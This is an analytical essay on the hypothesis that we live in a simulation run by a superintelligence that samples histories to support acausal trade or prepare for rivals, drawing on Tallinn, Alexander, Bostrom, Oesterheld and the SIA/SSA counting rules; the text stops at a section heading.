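# Acausal trade and the argument that we are simulated by a superintelligence sampling other universes

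## The argument and the ideas it needs

A superintelligence is a mind, usually an artificial one, that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of reasoning. Suppose many of them exist in separate universes that cannot exchange signals. Some writers think these minds could still bargain, each doing something the other values because each can predict the other's choice, and call this acausal trade. To bargain this way, a superintelligence has to work out which others exist, and one method is to simulate the histories that produce them. People who seem to live shortly before a superintelligence arrives might then be in one of those simulations. This is a special case of the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our experiences come from a computation that someone runs.

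### Tallinn's puzzle

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who launched Skype, reached a version of this idea through a puzzle about luck. In *Why Now?*, a talk at a conference on the future of AI called the Singularity Summit, Tallinn (2012) described the "singularity" as the moment when a computer first designs better computers without human help. In his account, this process continues until it reaches the limits of physics and most of the available matter has become computing hardware. He estimated that the era after the singularity lasts at least a trillion trillion times longer than the era before it, and called this estimate extremely conservative. Anyone alive in the twenty-first century would be living in the very short period just before the biggest event in the history of the universe, and a programmer might even help bring it about.

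Tallinn compared this with a lottery. Someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10^60 should conclude that they misunderstood the rules. Suppose that before the draw, the winner thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that they had misread the rules, and that if they had, half of all tickets would win. After the win, the odds favour the misreading by about 10^50 to one. Even a very implausible alternative becomes the more likely explanation if it makes the result ordinary.

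The lesson applies to us only if being born at a particular time is like drawing a ticket, which is disputed. Tallinn assumed that it is, and looked for a process that produces many pre-singularity moments. His candidate was a population of superintelligences that want to meet one another but find light too slow and travel too wasteful, so they simulate one another instead. He proposed that they do this with a tree search, which would produce a great many moments like ours.

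He discussed communication but not trade. Scott Alexander added trade in *The Hour I First Believed*, a blog post for April Fools' Day in which superintelligences calculate which other superintelligences probably exist in foreign universes so that they can bargain with them. In a closing aside, he wondered whether we are in a simulation that one of them is running to see which combinations of values make good partners. A forum post, *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, adds a statistical point. An AI cannot visit the other superintelligences, so it simulates how they may have come into being, and it needs many runs because that process is uncertain.

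### The argument step by step

Put together, these pieces make an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligences exist in many universes.
2. Some of them want to trade acausally with superintelligences in universes that they can never contact.
3. To do so they need to know the distribution of superintelligences, that is, how common superintelligences with different values, resources and dispositions to trade are across universes.
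4. They estimate that distribution by simulating the histories that lead to superintelligences.
5. Many of the observers in those simulations have experiences like ours.
6. So we should take seriously that we are among them, and read what we observe partly as evidence about the simulator's choices.

Premise 2 concerns only some superintelligences, and a small minority is enough if that minority runs enough simulations. The argument requires that simulated observers in our position greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.

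The argument also works with a motive other than acausal trade. In *Our Reality*, another forum post, the simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", the field's stock example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal, and it samples histories to map the rivals it may meet as it expands through space. Someone who finds acausal trade absurd can therefore replace premise 2 with rivalry and still face nearly all of the remaining argument. But the change affects later parts of the argument, because a simulator looking for enemies may want different histories from one looking for partners.

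### Computable universes and the multiverse

Premise 4 makes sense only if a computer can reproduce a history. A universe is computable if a program could, in principle, work out each of its states from the state before. Tallinn's example is a pool table, where one can calculate where the balls will stop from their positions and speeds. He regards a brain as a much larger pool table because it is made of atoms, and he thinks a program can account for quantum events by including randomness. His evidence, which is decent but not proof, is that nobody has yet seen a physical process that a computer could not model in principle.

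Premise 5 also requires that the people in the simulation have experiences and do not merely behave as if they did. The usual support for this is substrate-independence, the view that a mind can run on silicon as well as on nerve cells. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, assumes a weak form of this view, in which a computer would be conscious if it replicated the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron.

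A multiverse is a collection of universes, and the two main sources mean different collections. Tallinn's is the one that some cosmologists infer from the background radiation, a vast space in which the region we can see is only one of many. If the space is large enough, some of those regions contain copies of the Earth. Alexander uses an idea he credits to the physicist Max Tegmark, that every logically coherent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and that simpler structures exist "more" than complicated ones. Alexander's multiverse is much harder to believe in, but it almost guarantees premise 1, since any superintelligence that is mathematically possible exists somewhere in it. In Tallinn's, premise 1 depends on how often life arises and builds such machines.

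In this report, a foreign universe is a universe, or a region of ours, that the simulator can never exchange signals with. The host universe is the one that contains the simulator and its computer.

### Acausal trade

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a player scores more by defecting (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who reason this way end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

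If each player has a good model of the other, their choices match with some probability p. A player who cooperates can then expect 3p points, and a player who defects can expect p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperation has the higher expected score when p exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In Alexander's version, the models are perfect simulations of the players' brains, so p is 1, and each player can check that the other would accept the deal and keep to it without any message leaving either room.

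The disputed step is the use of p. Under causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects, a player should still defect, because one player's choice doesn't affect what happens in the other room. Defenders of acausal trade reply that the kind of reasoner a player is determines the player's choice, and that the other player has modelled that kind of reasoner.

No goods move between universes in this kind of trade. Alexander imagines a superintelligence that wants to protect all sentient beings and another, in a different universe, that wants as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker spares a small civilisation in its own universe, and in exchange the protector turns an uninhabited star in its own universe into paperclips. The trade is possible because each cares about what happens in a universe it will never see.

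In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know that the other exists. *Acausal trade*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, drops that condition, so a trader may have to estimate the probability that a partner with given goals exists and weight its efforts accordingly. If a favour uses 1 unit of resources and would bring back 10 from a partner who exists and reciprocates, it is worth doing only when the chance of such a partner is above 10 per cent. Those probabilities come from the distribution in premise 3.

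Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) makes a related proposal that does not need detailed simulation. It starts from what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that if I cooperate, others who reason as I do probably will too. Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators across the multiverse should maximise one weighted sum of their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes), and that even humans can get at least weak evidence about what those functions contain. If weak evidence is enough for a deal, a trader has less reason to run simulations.

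### Counting observers

Premise 5 is about numbers of observers, so drawing a conclusion about ourselves from it requires a rule for reasoning about which observer we are. There are two main candidates. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who have exactly our evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason within each possible world as if we were drawn at random from a chosen class of observers, called the reference class.

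Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, gives both as formulas. Let n be the number of observers in a world who share your evidence, and r the number in your reference class. The probability of a world is then proportional to:

- under SIA, its prior probability × n;
- under SSA, its prior probability × n/r.

One of his examples shows the differences. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle. If it lands tails, he creates ten humans in white rooms. You wake up as a human in a white room. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

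| Rule | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | ½ × 1 | ½ × 10 | 1/11 |
| SSA, chimpanzees in the reference class | ½ × 1/10 | ½ × 10/10 | 1/11 |
| SSA, humans only | ½ × 1/1 | ½ × 10/10 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the answer depends on whether you "could have been" a chimpanzee, and it is hard to say what would settle that. Carlsmith prefers SIA partly because it avoids this question, while granting that neither rule is especially attractive.

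Tallinn's puzzle resembles SSA reasoning. If the reference class includes the vast population that lives after the singularity, people as early as us are a tiny fraction of it, so our position calls for an explanation. Under SIA that later population is irrelevant, because none of its members has our evidence. SIA instead helps the argument by giving more weight to worlds in which our situation occurs more often. A world in which someone simulates it a million times gets a million times the weight of an otherwise equal world in which it occurs once.

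Within a given world, Carlsmith divides the probability equally among the observers with your evidence, so if you might be any of ten exact copies in ten numbered rooms, you are 10 per cent likely to be in room 1. In Tallinn's talk, a programmer called Fred spends a day as two identical copies in two identical rooms without noticing. Tallinn thinks it absurd to ask which room Fred was in, since he was in both. On Tallinn's view, the conclusion would be that most of our copies are simulated, whereas Carlsmith would say that we are probably simulated.

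### Simplicity priors

Both formulas begin with a prior probability, the weight a world has before anyone counts observers. A simplicity prior halves that weight for each additional bit in the shortest full description of the hypothesis. A hypothesis that takes 110 bits to state starts with 1/1024 of the probability of one that takes 100. The post *Dreams of AIXI* describes an extreme use of this idea. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, searches through all the programs that correctly predict its observations so far and gives shorter ones more weight.

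If the simulation hypothesis takes 20 bits more to describe than its rival, a simplicity prior makes it about a million times less probable. Under SIA, it then needs about a million times as many observers in our situation to become equally probable. Alexander's multiverse also gives simpler universes more weight, but that weight measures how much a universe exists rather than how strongly we should believe in it.

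### Bostrom's simulation argument

The argument builds on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. A civilisation that has most of the technology physics allows, which Bostrom calls "posthuman", could build a planet-sized computer. He estimates that this computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in under a ten-millionth of a second. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman, g the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their own past, and N the average number of these ancestor-simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulated history holds as many people as a real one, the share of people like us who live in simulations is fgN/(fgN + 1). If f is one in ten, g is one in a hundred and N is a million, the share is 99.9 per cent. N could be far larger, so the share is close to one unless f or g is close to zero. At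 least one of three propositions must therefore be true: civilisations like ours almost never become posthuman; those that do almost never run many ancestor-simulations; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Bostrom suggests dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three.

In the acausal-trade argument, the simulators need not be anyone's descendants, and they can be machines built by aliens under other laws of physics. Bostrom's first proposition therefore gives less reason to doubt that we are simulated than it seems to, because a species can die out and leave behind a superintelligence, perhaps the one that killed it, that goes on to run simulations.

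The simulators in this argument also have a specific purpose. Bostrom's second proposition is true if advanced civilisations lose interest in the past, but premises 2 to 4 give them a practical reason to stay interested. Bostrom thought that living in a simulation should change our other beliefs only slightly, since we understand so little of what posthumans would want. If we know what a simulation is for, we can begin to guess which histories the simulator runs, how often, and when it stops them. However, this argument needs more premises than Bostrom's, and any of the extra ones may be false.

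### Where the objections fall

Premise 1 fails if there is no multiverse of the right kind, or if superintelligences hardly ever arise in it. The most direct attack on premise 2 is *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen 2022), a critique of Alexander which argues that acausal trade is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. A critic can object to premise 3 by saying that rough guesses about other minds are enough to trade on, and to premise 4 by saying that a superintelligence could learn the distribution with less computation than running whole histories with people in them would take.

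Premise 5 is doubtful if a simulator would use its computing power on other moments or other species. We seem to be years or decades away from a superintelligence, and an efficient search might concentrate on the last seconds before one is created.

Other objections dispute the step from the five premises to the conclusion, not the premises themselves. Some critics deny that the probability that we are simulated equals the share of observers who are simulated, and the choice between SIA and SSA matters here too. The simplicity objection is that a simulated world takes longer to describe than an unsimulated one and so has a lower prior probability. Another objection, to the second half of the conclusion, is that even if we are simulated, we may know too little about the simulator to learn anything from what we see. Tallinn, who offered his scenario only as a hypothesis, thought that people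 who accept it should still behave as if they lived in an ordinary physical universe.

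## Why a trader would want to know which superintelligences exist

A superintelligence that trades acausally does favours for minds it will never meet. It can easily waste those favours by making things that nobody elsewhere wants, or by pleasing minds that never return them. To avoid this, it has to know what other superintelligences value, what they can produce, and how many of them reciprocate. Premise 3 depends on how much that knowledge is worth, and premise 4 on whether simulation is a sensible way to get it.

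According to the wiki entry on LessWrong, a superintelligence can infer that others probably exist, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal and minds in many places will therefore tend to acquire it. This inference is fairly easy, but it doesn't tell a trader what to build.

Oesterheld lists five conditions for a trading partner. It must care about the state of the world, not only its own actions or moods, and it must care about the regions where other traders live. Others must be able to work out its values and have the power to further them, and everyone must end up better off than without the deal. The paper imagines a species called the Namuhs, who are gifted decision theorists but care only about Namuhs. We could do nothing for them, because their bodies need slightly different physics. In another example, a queen who wants paperclips and a king who wants staples live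 in separate universes, and each owns a hundred tons of steel. They have no reason to trade, because each staple the queen makes for the king uses steel she could have made into a paperclip. They could both gain if her universe were better for making staples and his were better for making paperclips. Universes with different physics could well differ in this way, but a trader can find such bargains only if it knows what others want and what their universes are good for.

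### Oesterheld's compromise

Followers of Oesterheld's proposal now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. Some of the research took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's web page *Overview* lists further work from 2023 to 2025, although the subject is not currently one of CLR's priorities.

In one of the paper's examples, three players own cakes and cannot talk to each other. Player 1 has one vanilla cake and one strawberry cake, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. If a cake of a player's less-liked flavour counts as 1 point, as does either flavour for player 3, their holdings are worth 3, 3 and 1. If player 1 instead had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 had one strawberry, and player 3 had two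 vanilla, the scores would rise to 5, 4 and 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also be better for everyone, and players who cannot talk have no obvious way to settle on one.

Oesterheld therefore looks for a common standard instead of a common plan. Every party adopts the same compromise utility function, u*, and does whatever scores best on it at home. The main requirement on u* is mild: if every party likes prospect P at least as much as prospect Q, u* must not rank P below Q. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that this is enough to fix its form:

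u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the parties' own utility functions and the λs are non-negative weights. A sum also suits traders who cannot coordinate. If each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe, so is u*, and each trader can maximise the contribution from its own universe without knowing what the others are doing. This doesn't hold for goals such as wanting one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere, because a second proof adds nothing.

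The theorem would still let each trader give its own values most of the weight. But suppose two traders are in symmetrical positions, and each will at some point choose between x points for itself and slightly more, x + ε, for the other. If both favour themselves, then for a small enough ε both take the x, though each would have got x + ε if both had given. This is the argument for everyone using the same impartial weights. Oesterheld is only moderately confident that every biased weighting wastes something in this way, and has no formal proof.

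It is harder to say what the impartial weights are. A utility function has no natural scale, since u and 100u describe the same preferences, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone fixes the units. One could rescale every function to run from 0 to 1. But then a millionaire who compromises with a beggar spends half the fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets little back, so the millionaire has no reason to join. Oesterheld prefers weights that give each party the same expected gain over having no compromise:

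E[uᵢ | everyone adopts u*] − E[uᵢ | no compromise]

This may need a correction so that a value system gains in proportion to the resources its holders contribute, but the paper leaves the exact form of the correction open.

To calculate those gains, a trader needs to estimate which value systems the participants hold, how common each one is, and what resources its holders have. An error in these estimates can change what the trader should do. Suppose a star can yield either 3 units of value under one value system or 2 units under another. The trader should use the star for the first if the two deserve equal weight, but for the second if it deserves more than 1.5 times the first's weight. A trader who hardly knows what a value system contains can also do little for it, even if its weight is high.

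However, knowledge can also hurt, which is a problem for premise 3. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a distant machine makes cake that is either strawberry or vanilla. Each of two traders will get one button that sends some cake to itself and another that sends 20 per cent more to the other trader, and each may press only one. Trader 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and trader 2 the reverse. If they commit to maximising the unweighted sum of their utilities before they learn the flavour, all the cake goes to whoever likes it more. If the flavours are equally likely and the first button sends one unit, worth 2 points to a trader who prefers that flavour and 1 point to the other, each trader expects 2.2 points from this deal. If they learn the flavour first, the trader who likes it less no longer has a reason to accept. The natural replacement is for each to send its cake to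 the other, which is worth 1.8 points on average. Without any cooperation, each trader averages 1.5 points.

So traders should decide how to share before they find out how strong their own positions are. Alexander, in *The Hour I First Believed*, reaches a similar conclusion using a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin and, on heads, asks you for $5. On tails he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay on heads. Someone designing a mind before the toss would want it to pay. For the same reason, Alexander thinks, strong superintelligences might agree to give weak ones more weight than their strength would earn them, which might also simplify the calculation. A trader in such a pact needs to know less about how powerful the others are, but it still has to know what they want.

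A trader needs to know its partners' values more precisely if small errors would ruin the outcome for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human values are fragile in this way. A mind that had nearly all of them but lacked boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Oesterheld thinks this goes too far, since such a future would be dull but still much better than one full of suffering. A trader also doesn't have to match the values of one particular species. If the values of evolved minds fill a continuous region, a small error benefits slightly different partners from the ones the trader had in mind, but if they form small clusters with empty space between them, it benefits nobody. On Earth, values cluster around religions and nations, though Oesterheld guesses that the gaps are partly accidents of history that other planets fill in. A trader that expects separate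 clusters has much more reason to simulate detailed histories than one that expects a continuous region.

### What the knowledge is worth

In Oesterheld's simplest calculation, the number of partners doesn't affect whether a trader should cooperate. Suppose n traders all make the same choice, either to make b points for themselves or to give B points to each of k traders drawn at random from the n. If they all give, each can expect n × k/n = k gifts, so giving leaves each trader better off when kB is greater than b, whatever n is. The number of defectors doesn't matter either, but only because defectors receive no gifts.

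Suppose instead that a trader can't tell cooperators from defectors, and that a share s of all agents reciprocates. The trader now expects ks gifts rather than k. Let each trader make one gift, giving up 1 unit of value so that the receiver gains 2. The expected gain is 2s − 1, so giving is worthwhile only if more than half of agents reciprocate. Suppose the trader thinks s is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8.

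| Share that reciprocates | Gain if it gives without knowing | Gain if it knows the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 (it does not give) |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Average | 0 | 0.3 |

A trader that doesn't know which superintelligences exist does no better by trading than by not trading. If it knows, it gains an average of 0.3 for each unit it has available to trade, so it should give up at most 0.3 per unit to find out. A superintelligence with a million stars to trade should be willing to use up to 300,000 of them to learn which others exist.

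The answer is worth this much because the trader starts out equally inclined to give or refuse. If the possible shares were 0.6 and 0.8, it would give in either case, so the answer would be worth nothing. If it were 90 per cent sure that the share was 0.8, it would expect to gain 0.48 without further research and 0.54 if it could learn the share before deciding, so the answer would be worth 0.06.

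This is a problem for premise 4, because a trader could use methods that need less computation than simulation. Suppose general reasoning about evolution and technology gives the right answer nine times in ten. A trader who follows it gains 0.24 on average. Perfect simulations would then add only 0.06, a fifth of what they seemed to be worth.

Trade is also limited by what the partners know. Suppose that giving an amount of help a reduces the giver's gain by a²/2, and that each of two traders thinks the other exists with probability q. If their choices match, a trader who gives a expects to gain qa − a²/2, which is greatest at q²/2, when a = q. At q = ½ the expected gain is 1/8. If each could find out for certain whether the other existed, both would give 1 whenever the other did, and the expected gain would double to 1/4. Doubt reduces the gain because the partner may not exist, and because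 a partner that does exist has its own doubts and gives less. A trader can remove its own doubts by research, but it can't tell others that it exists. A superintelligence of a kind that others rarely find in their models will therefore get little from them, however carefully it studies them.

### How much a trader would spend

Some people who find it surprising that we live at an apparent turning point in history have considered acausal trade as an explanation. Simulations of the past would concentrate on turning points, but that makes our position less surprising only if they contain a significant share of all future minds. Otherwise, it would still be surprising to be in one. Trade could explain why there would be so many simulations. If a trader can bargain with a civilisation only by knowing which values it settled on after its turning point, the trader might devote a significant share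 of its resources to simulating the turning points of many other civilisations.

The figure of 0.3 makes spending on that scale look less absurd, but it is the most a trader should spend, and finding the answer may take far less. The majority result from eleven independent, unbiased histories would distinguish a share of 0.2 from one of 0.8 about 99 per cent of the time. Large numbers of runs make sense for finer questions. Finding a value system that appears in one history in a million would take about a million runs on average, and a trader hoping for an unusually good bargain may want to find it. The suggestion therefore works only if the distribution includes rare superintelligences that are worth finding.

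The argument also assumes that turning points are the right thing to simulate. Most of what a trader needs to know about a species may follow from its biology, in which case the trader would spend its computing power simulating evolution and might skip the twenty-first century. The usual answer is that technological societies are hard to predict without simulating them, because people react to predictions and change course. Oesterheld adds that it may be difficult to program an AI to pursue one's goals, so a superintelligence may not share the values of the species that built it. If so, even a perfect account of human biology wouldn't reveal the machine's goals, and a trader would learn more about them from the years in which people build it.

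Turning points can be miserable to live through, and some of the values in any broad compromise will count the misery of simulated people as a loss. Traders who take those values into account should prefer methods that create as few such lives as possible.

Another difficulty is that a trader may care more about mature superintelligences than about their origins, because it will bargain with the mature ones. It might spend nearly all of its budget modelling them. The reply is that origins show which superintelligences there are to trade with. A trader could study in great detail how a paperclip maximiser negotiates without learning how often civilisations produce one.

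If Bostrom's estimate of what a planet-sized computer can do is roughly right, even a small share of the available computing power could simulate a great many histories. That may be enough under SIA, since the mature minds don't count, but Tallinn's puzzle would return under SSA if the reference class included them.

The trader may not have to run the simulations itself. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a forum dialogue, argues that even a simulation of Earth run for entertainment or social science would show who holds power once advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Its owner could sell this information to traders in the same universe, who would then run fewer simulations of their own. A commenter doubts that the sale would happen, because people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it. If it does happen,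 the trade motive adds fewer simulations than it otherwise would, since traders would get some of their information from simulations that would have run anyway.

### Bargaining without simulating

Perhaps simulation is a poor tool for bargaining in the first place. If A simulates B, and B is busy simulating A, then A has to simulate B's simulation of A, and so on without end. Some defenders of acausal trade think that advanced minds would write proofs about each other instead. The logic that makes this possible is short. Let x stand for "all of us cooperate" and □x for "x is provable". Each agent follows the rule: cooperate if you can prove that □x implies x. If such a proof exists, everyone cooperates, so □(□x → x) implies x. A result called Payor's lemma shows that x then follows:

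1. If x is true, then "□x implies x" is trivially true. So a proof of x gives a proof of "□x implies x".
2. By the rule, a proof of "□x implies x" leads everyone to cooperate. Together with step 1, this shows that □x implies x.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof of "□x implies x", which is what the rule asks for, so everyone cooperates.

With proofs, no agent has to simulate another, so the regress never starts. Critics reply that searching for proofs is intractable in realistic cases and that nobody knows how to extend the result far beyond toy games. More important for premise 3, the proof assumes that every agent follows the rule. A superintelligence that will never see its partner's program needs some other reason to think that minds with this rule are common. A trader therefore still needs to estimate the distribution of superintelligences, even if proofs can replace the simulated negotiation.

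The same defenders also doubt that trades between particular pairs matter much. They think a trader would do better to work out what the whole population of traders values and produce that, because many partners would then reward it at once. They expect the population to agree on norms such as respect for others' boundaries, which a mind can find by reflection, much as moral philosophers do. If common norms exist and reflection finds them, this would remove most of the need to know which superintelligences exist. But reflection might not find them if they depend on facts about the multiverse that nobody on Earth knows.

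*Who's afraid of acausal trades* gives a more specific reason to ignore individual partners. Any one of them makes up perhaps 10^-100 of the possibilities, so a mind that gave it a proportional share of its computing power would give it less than one atom working for a nanosecond. For each partner who wants something, there are others who want the opposite. This is a good argument against obeying a particular imagined superintelligence, but a much weaker one against finding out which superintelligences exist, because a trader that learned which of two opposite demands was more common would gain a reason to act.

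Others doubt that acausal trade has any useful large-scale order, and think that a trader dealing with arbitrary partners needs full, perfectly accurate simulations of them. An intermediate view is that the population of traders may resemble an economy. Economists predict a good deal without modelling each person, and a coarse model of the multiverse might likewise provide a fair part of the information that full simulations would. Each further simulation would then add less, but still something, and a superintelligence would use both coarse models and simulations. This view seems the most plausible, and it is enough for premise 4 if the superintelligence still runs a large number of simulations.

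A commenter on *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* raises another problem for traders that rely on samples. No one can simulate every civilisation, so one that gives nothing can still hope to benefit from traders that never simulated it. If enough civilisations free-ride like this, trade may collapse. The reply is that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated by a million others on average. Those simulators could withhold rewards from a civilisation unless they see it being generous to the ones it simulates. This arrangement might be stable, but nobody in the exchange shows that superintelligences would arrive at it. If they did, traders would have a reason to keep simulating each other after they knew the general statistics.

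### Alexander's pact and Heinen's critique

In *The Hour I First Believed*, superintelligences not only exchange favours but merge their values. Alexander starts with two AIs that meet in one galaxy, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can skip the war and rewrite themselves as one mind that wants a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Superintelligences in different universes work out how their negotiations would go, and each adopts an average of everyone's values. Alexander claims that joining always benefits a superintelligence, so every sane one will do it. Oesterheld's examples count against this, because the two monarchs and the Namuhs had nothing to gain from a compromise.

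Heinen's case against the trade underlying the pact begins with perfect simulations, and this part of it has three premises:

1. A perfect simulation is qualitatively identical to a real universe.
2. Real universes cannot communicate.
3. A trader has to observe its simulations in order to trade.

The argument that the host can't observe a perfect simulation, and that there is therefore no trade, uses "real universe" in two senses. Foreign universes can't communicate with the host because no signal can cross between them. But a simulation runs on a computer in the host's universe, and the host can read the computer's memory, however closely the contents resemble a foreign universe. In the same way, someone with a copy of a book can learn what is in the original without receiving anything from its owner.

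Heinen's argument about imperfect simulations is better. A small error grows over time until the simulation no longer matches its original, and the host can't detect the mismatch because it has no access to the original. The problem is worse for minds that grow more complex than their simulators. The traders could agree on a limit on complexity, but they would need acausal trade to reach the agreement, so the solution is circular. This argument seriously weakens Alexander's picture, in which superintelligences determine exactly what is in other universes at each moment.

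This matters less to a trader who wants statistics, because a simulated history can diverge from every actual one and still be a fair sample of the histories that occur. The accuracy a trader needs to make a deal depends on how favourable the deal is. In Oesterheld's case, two traders each choose between keeping a reward and giving the other a larger one. If their choices match with probability a, giving is worthwhile when the gift is worth more than 1/(2a − 1) times what the giver could have kept. The gift has to be worth 1.67 times as much at 80 per cent accuracy, 5 times at 60 per cent, and 50 times at 51 per cent. As a trader's models get worse, the less favourable deals stop being worthwhile first, and only the very favourable ones remain.

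Errors that all the runs share are more dangerous. If the simulator is wrong about how civilisations usually build their first superintelligence, a million simulated histories will repeat the mistake, and running more will make the simulator more confident in it. Heinen's point that the host has no original to check against fully applies here.

### Preparing for rivals

These objections to trade don't affect the rival motive, because a superintelligence may still want to know what expansionist aliens, or the machines they built, will be like. Causal decision theory recommends this research, so the superintelligence can want it without relying on any unusual decision theory. The simulator can also check its results by comparing any rival that arrives with its models.

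Such a simulator has a narrower interest than a trader. It can ignore universes it will never reach and laws of physics that don't hold in its own, and the share of minds that reciprocate acausally matters little to it. It needs to know how many expanding civilisations its region contains, when they set out, how strong they have become and what they want. Their goals matter because two powers that meet may prefer Alexander's 60–40 merger to a war, and they can agree on the proportions only if both can estimate who would have won.

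## How the simulator would sample histories

A superintelligence looking for partners and one preparing for rivals could use the same basic procedure:

1. Choose physical laws and a starting state, picking each combination as often as the simulator believes it occurs.
2. Run the history forward until it produces a superintelligence or can no longer produce one.
3. Record what the superintelligence wants, what it controls and whether it would return a favour.
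4. Start again.

After many rounds, the share of runs that end in a certain kind of superintelligence is an estimate of how common that kind is. The simulator still has to decide which histories to run, how often, in what detail and when to stop them. These choices make up its sampling policy. Premise 5 depends on this policy, because a different one would put a different number of simulated people in circumstances like ours.

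*Our Reality* gives a reason to begin with living things. Evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind than programming can, so a simulator can cover the evolved species first and then see what machines they build. Tallinn describes a more direct method than starting from physics, a search of "mind space" in which a superintelligence simulates possible superintelligences one after another and keeps those that look useful to talk to. But a program can have nearly any goal, so a list of possible minds contains almost no information about which ones exist.

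### Tallinn's tree search

Running every history from the beginning would repeat a lot of work. Tallinn's solution is a tree search. The simulator runs one history until a superintelligence appears, rewinds it a little, changes something and runs it forward again. Then it rewinds a little further and does the same. Tallinn compares this to making a computer-generated film of the universe by erasing the last frame and drawing a different one, then erasing the last two and redrawing them differently, and so on.

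Computing the shared past only once can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose a million superintelligences come from histories that are the same for 13.8 billion years and differ only in the last fifty. Simulating each history separately would take 13.8 million billion simulated years. The tree takes 13.85 billion, nearly a million times fewer. It also needs little memory, since the simulator only has to keep saved states along the branch it is working on.

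Such a tree contains the early past once and the last moments once per branch, so the number of simulated moments rises exponentially towards the endpoint. If the number of branches doubles every year, each year occurs twice as often as the one before it. Half of all simulated years are then copies of the final year, three quarters fall in the last two years, and 99.9 per cent fall in the last ten. More generally, if the number of branches doubles every d years, the share of simulated time more than t years before the endpoint is 2^(−t/d).

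| Branches double every | Share more than 1 year before the endpoint | Share more than 10 years before it |
|---|---|---|
| day | about 1 in 10^110 | about 1 in 10^1,100 |
| month | 1 in 4,096 | about 1 in 10^36 |
| year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| decade | 93 per cent | 1 in 2 |

### Our distance from the endpoint

Some readers of Tallinn's talk objected that we are too far from the singularity. If superintelligences search as efficiently as possible, and the number of simulated people grows exponentially until the end, we should be a fraction of a second away from it, but we seem to be years or decades away. *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* describes Tallinn's search as spending most of its time right before superintelligences emerge. That is true of every row in the table, but "right before" means the last day in the first row and the last few decades in the fourth.

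Tallinn's description doesn't specify the doubling time, but the simulator's limited computing power restricts it. A tree that has doubled n times has 2^n endpoints, so a simulator that can simulate at most 10^30 endpoints gets about a hundred doublings. If the branches doubled every second, it would use them all in under two minutes. It would end up with 10^30 superintelligences whose makers had lived identical lives until the last hundred seconds, so nearly all the superintelligences would want the same things. A simulator that followed Tallinn's recipe exactly could easily get this result, because by rewinding one small step at a time it would run out of computing power before it reached any event that made much difference.

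A pollster who interviews everyone in one household has the same problem. If the outcomes of two branches from the same trunk have correlation ρ, then m branches are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent histories. With ρ at 0.5, a million branches are worth about two. The eleven independent histories that would distinguish a reciprocating share of 0.2 from one of 0.8 are better evidence than a million branches from one trunk.

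So the simulator needs many trunks, and it has to choose how many branches to grow on each. If a trunk takes k times as much computation as a branch, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the best number of branches per trunk as √(k(1 − ρ)/ρ). Suppose the branches separate thirty years before the endpoint and a trunk takes a million times as much computation as a branch. With ρ at 0.5, the simulator should grow a thousand branches on each trunk. It then simulates each of the last thirty years a thousand times as often as any earlier year. If the simulator computes early history coarsely, each trunk takes less computation and needs fewer branches. When a trunk takes only 10,000 times as much computation as a branch, the best number is a hundred. But a coarse trunk may contain no people, in which case all the simulated people still live in the last thirty years.

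Under a policy like this, being decades from the end isn't odd. But the objection is still a problem for anyone who uses the tree to explain why we live so close to the singularity. Fast doubling explains our closeness well but makes it hard to explain why we aren't even closer. If the branches double every year and superintelligence is thirty years away, only about one simulated year in a billion is as early as ours. Slow doubling makes our distance unsurprising, but it explains less of the closeness.

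How much that matters depends on the counting rule. Under SIA, only simulations of our own moment count, so the number of simulations of later moments makes no difference. A tree whose branches double every year and that ends with 10^30 endpoints still contains about 10^21 copies of each moment thirty years before the end. A large enough set of unbranched histories could contain as many.

### When a run stops

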